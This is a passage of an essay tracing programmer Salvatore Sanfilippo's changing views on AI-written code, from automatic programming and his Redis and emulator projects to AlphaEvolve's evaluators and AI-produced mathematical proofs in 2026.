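The Streams job is the most informative because Sanfilippo had already done the work himself and could compare the results. But the design document contained his ideas, so the test shows that Claude Code could turn a design into code, not whether it could have produced the design. He concluded that for most projects it no longer made sense to write the code yourself, except for fun. He thought the interesting part was now deciding what to do and how to do it, and that LLMs were "great partners" for working out the how.

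### What automatic programming leaves to people

On 31 January he named this way of working "automatic programming", defining it on antirez as using AI to write software that aims for high quality and closely follows the programmer's own vision. The programmer can step in at any level, from the overall design to how a single function should work. In vibe coding, by contrast, a person describes the goal in general terms, accepts whatever the LLM produces and at most reports what doesn't work.

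He concluded, "Programming is now automatic, vision is not (yet)". He gave Redis as an example, writing that it had little technical novelty at the start and that any competent system programmer could have written its parts, but that it became useful because of the ideas behind it. This is a different human advantage from the one he claimed in May 2025, which was that people were better at finding odd solutions to a problem somebody had already stated. Vision means knowing what is worth building, and a programmer can have it without inventing anything like the XOR check.

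Two projects show how much guidance Sanfilippo still had to give. In February, he described on his blog, antirez, how he had Claude Code write an emulator for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. Claude Code had documentation and test programs but no internet access, and Sanfilippo didn't help it once it had started. In 20 to 30 minutes it wrote 1,200 lines of C that passed two demanding tests of the processor's instructions.

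The agent next wrote an emulator for the ZX Spectrum, a home computer built around the Z80. The emulator ran a game after about ten minutes, but when Sanfilippo asked for loading from simulated cassette tapes, the agent got the timing wrong. It could not easily watch the screen during loading, so it lacked the kind of feedback it had from the processor tests. A short hint about structure was enough to fix this, as it had been with the Bloom filter in January 2024. Sanfilippo told the agent to reorganise two functions so that a program could advance the machine one step at a time, and the tapes loaded a few minutes later.

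The other project was a new Array type for Redis, which took him four months. He estimated on his blog in May that without LLMs he could have built only a simpler array type in the same time. He spent the first month on a specification, starting it by hand and then refining it in discussion with LLMs. In the second month he realised that he had chosen the wrong structure, because a user who stored one item at a very high position would force Redis to reserve far too much memory. He fixed this by adding another level to the structure. He then read all the code line by line and found many small inefficiencies and design errors, although the code worked and had been extensively tested. He concluded that for high-quality system programming "you have to still be fully involved".

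### From reading code to controlling ideas

By June he had a more exact view of the quality of AI-written code. He wrote on antirez that it fell short of the best hand-written software in structure and economy, but that with good management it usually beat decent hand-written code. He called this a feeling and gave no measurements.

On 13 July he went further, in "Control the ideas, not the code". He still checked all the AI-generated code he contributed to Redis, out of respect for users who would read it, but he believed this was "mostly pointless". He argued that nobody can properly review 5,000 lines of code a day, and that reviewing takes time away from testing and thinking about new features. He thought LLMs were very good at locally optimal code and "worse (but improving) with big ideas", so he advised programmers to ask the model how a part is designed and judge the answer. He was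 working on a change that would halve the memory used by sorted sets, and he expected reviews by two new models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT 5.6, to find far more errors in it than he would.

Only ten weeks earlier, he had found faults in the Array code by reading it. He attributed the change to newer models, and the Array project partly supports his later view. The most serious mistake was in his own design for what users should be able to do with the type, and reading the code would not have helped much with that. The smaller faults are harder to reconcile with his later view, because he found them in code that had passed its tests.

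There are also reasons to read code besides finding bugs. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* (2026) mentions audits for legal compliance, and adds that clear code is also easier for agents to work with. Sanfilippo himself made an exception for young programmers. He was unsure how they would learn to picture how a system works, and thought they should still write something like a small database or interpreter.

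He also needed to steer LLMs less. Adding the first two models to DwarfStar, his program for running LLMs on a user's own hardware, had taken a lot of guidance from him. On 22 July he reported on antirez that GPT 5.6 had added another automatically in about two hours. He credited both the stronger model and the good examples already in the code. Three days later, on antirez, he compared the programmer's new role to that of Linus Torvalds, who created Linux but long ago stopped writing most of its code and now decides its direction.

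As of 2 December 2026, Sanfilippo had not discussed that autumn's mathematical results on his blog, antirez. His latest post there, from 28 July, was about AI safety.

Sanfilippo has roughly kept his claim about ideas but dropped his claim about code. He never said that AI writes code as well as the best programmers, but he stopped thinking that the difference mattered for most projects. His claim about ideas also became much weaker, going from "extremely hard for LLMs" to "worse (but improving)". The XOR check was a local trick, whereas by July 2026 he meant the design of a whole program, although he still listed "optimizations tricks" among the things programmers should spend their time on.

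### AlphaEvolve and the need for a test

Inventive solutions may never have been extremely hard for LLMs, since AlphaEvolve was already producing some in May 2025. When Google DeepMind announced the system, it had tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It had also found a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. However, the user usually supplies the evaluator, the test that scores AlphaEvolve's programs, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote.

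*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source program, built by other researchers, that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

Sanfilippo asked for a better idea three times in one chat, and Gemini had no way to test any of its ideas. If someone had used AlphaEvolve on his bug instead, the evaluator would have loaded many sound and corrupted graphs, rejected any check that misjudged one, and timed the remaining checks. An XOR register could have been the fastest check to pass even if the evaluator required perfect accuracy, because no practical number of trials would reveal an error rate of 2<sup>−128</sup>.

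The unsafe version, however, would have scored just as well. Random corruption rarely makes raw pointers cancel, so the evaluator would not have favored a salted hash unless its writer had thought of an attacker and included malicious files. If those files had contained repeated links, the search would also have exposed the gap that both Sanfilippo and Gemini missed. AlphaEvolve might have found the trick for him, but he would still have had to decide what counted as a sound check.

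Experience with AlphaEvolve suggests that this is a large part of the work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), on computing on encrypted data with Google's AI chips, says a person must supply expert instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using the system for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what it rewarded, because many details of what they wanted became clear only once they saw early results.

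A better search also cannot make up for a weak model indefinitely. Sanfilippo made this argument about security bugs in April 2026, writing that if you run a model on the same code repeatedly, you eventually exhaust the paths it can explore, and its intelligence sets the limit. AlphaEvolve partly avoids this limit by building on its best earlier attempts, but it still depends on an LLM to propose something useful.

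### Proofs and algorithms in 2026

The models then became much better. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture was about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and considered it innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, so people and AI each added something the other had missed.

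On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so an efficient way to do that would also solve a huge class of problems thought to have no efficient solution. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the write-up felt like the work of someone on psychedelics, and that much of it was unclear or made no sense.

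Lean, a program that checks every logical step, had nonetheless verified the proof. According to Aaronson, almost no human yet understood any of the 372. People were also still producing their own results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported that three computer scientists had heard rumours of an AI proof and hurried to publish a milestone ahead of it.

Matrix multiplication shows how far AI had come since AlphaEvolve. The number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*<sup>ω</sup>, and the aim is to find the smallest possible ω. The schoolbook method gives 3, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method gives about 2.81. AlphaEvolve's method for 4 × 4 matrices, applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, gives log<sub>4</sub> 48, or about 2.79. Other methods had already reached about 2.37, so AlphaEvolve had improved the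 4 × 4 case but not the overall record.

In October OpenAI's AI reached 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it proved that no method can do better, as Aaronson (2026) explained the next day in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. This proof surprised him more than the 9/4 result, because he had never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in his field.

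Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, on 23 November, Anthropic first. Small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of a matrix. The conjecture is that no such circuit can compute the permanent, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit size for the permanent must grow at least as fast as exp(Ω(log<sup>4/3</sup> *n*)), and OpenAI's gives the slightly weaker bound exp(Ω(log<sup>5/4</sup> *n*)). Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

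After these results, nobody can reasonably say that inventive solutions are extremely hard for LLMs in general. By any fair standard, LLMs have now matched the inventiveness of AlphaGo's move 37. The results are weaker evidence of how reliably an LLM will have a good idea when a programmer asks for one, since a list of 372 successes leaves out the failures. Each problem was also stated exactly. Sanfilippo had praised people for "strange and imprecise solutions", but a proof has to be precise. Part of his achievement was seeing that a safety check could give up certainty, which is a decision nobody has to make when proving a theorem.

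Tao has predicted that people will keep the creative parts of mathematics while AI does most of the technical work, according to a June IEEE Spectrum article that Willison (2026) quotes. The Unique Games proof fits this prediction badly, because the AI produced the proof and people were left to understand it.

### Longer programming tasks

Proofs are weak evidence about ordinary programming. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates models' time horizons on mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR has since reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

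A longer time horizon would not refute Sanfilippo's claim about ideas, because the length of a task is a poor guide to how much originality it needs. A 20-hour task can consist of routine steps. However, a coding agent with access to the Redis code could have timed the sorted lists itself and then tried something else, which Gemini could not do in his chat.

AI also does better on very large projects when it can check its own work. In August 2026 Willison quoted Paul Dix on a million lines of AI-written code that now run on millions of developers' machines. The AI had translated an existing program into another language, so it could always compare its version with the original. Dix thought that discounting the work for this reason undersold the achievement. He thought AI could refine very complex software until it worked if people built a way to verify it and gave proper direction. A new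 design has no original to compare with, so somebody still has to decide what it should do and which failures matter.
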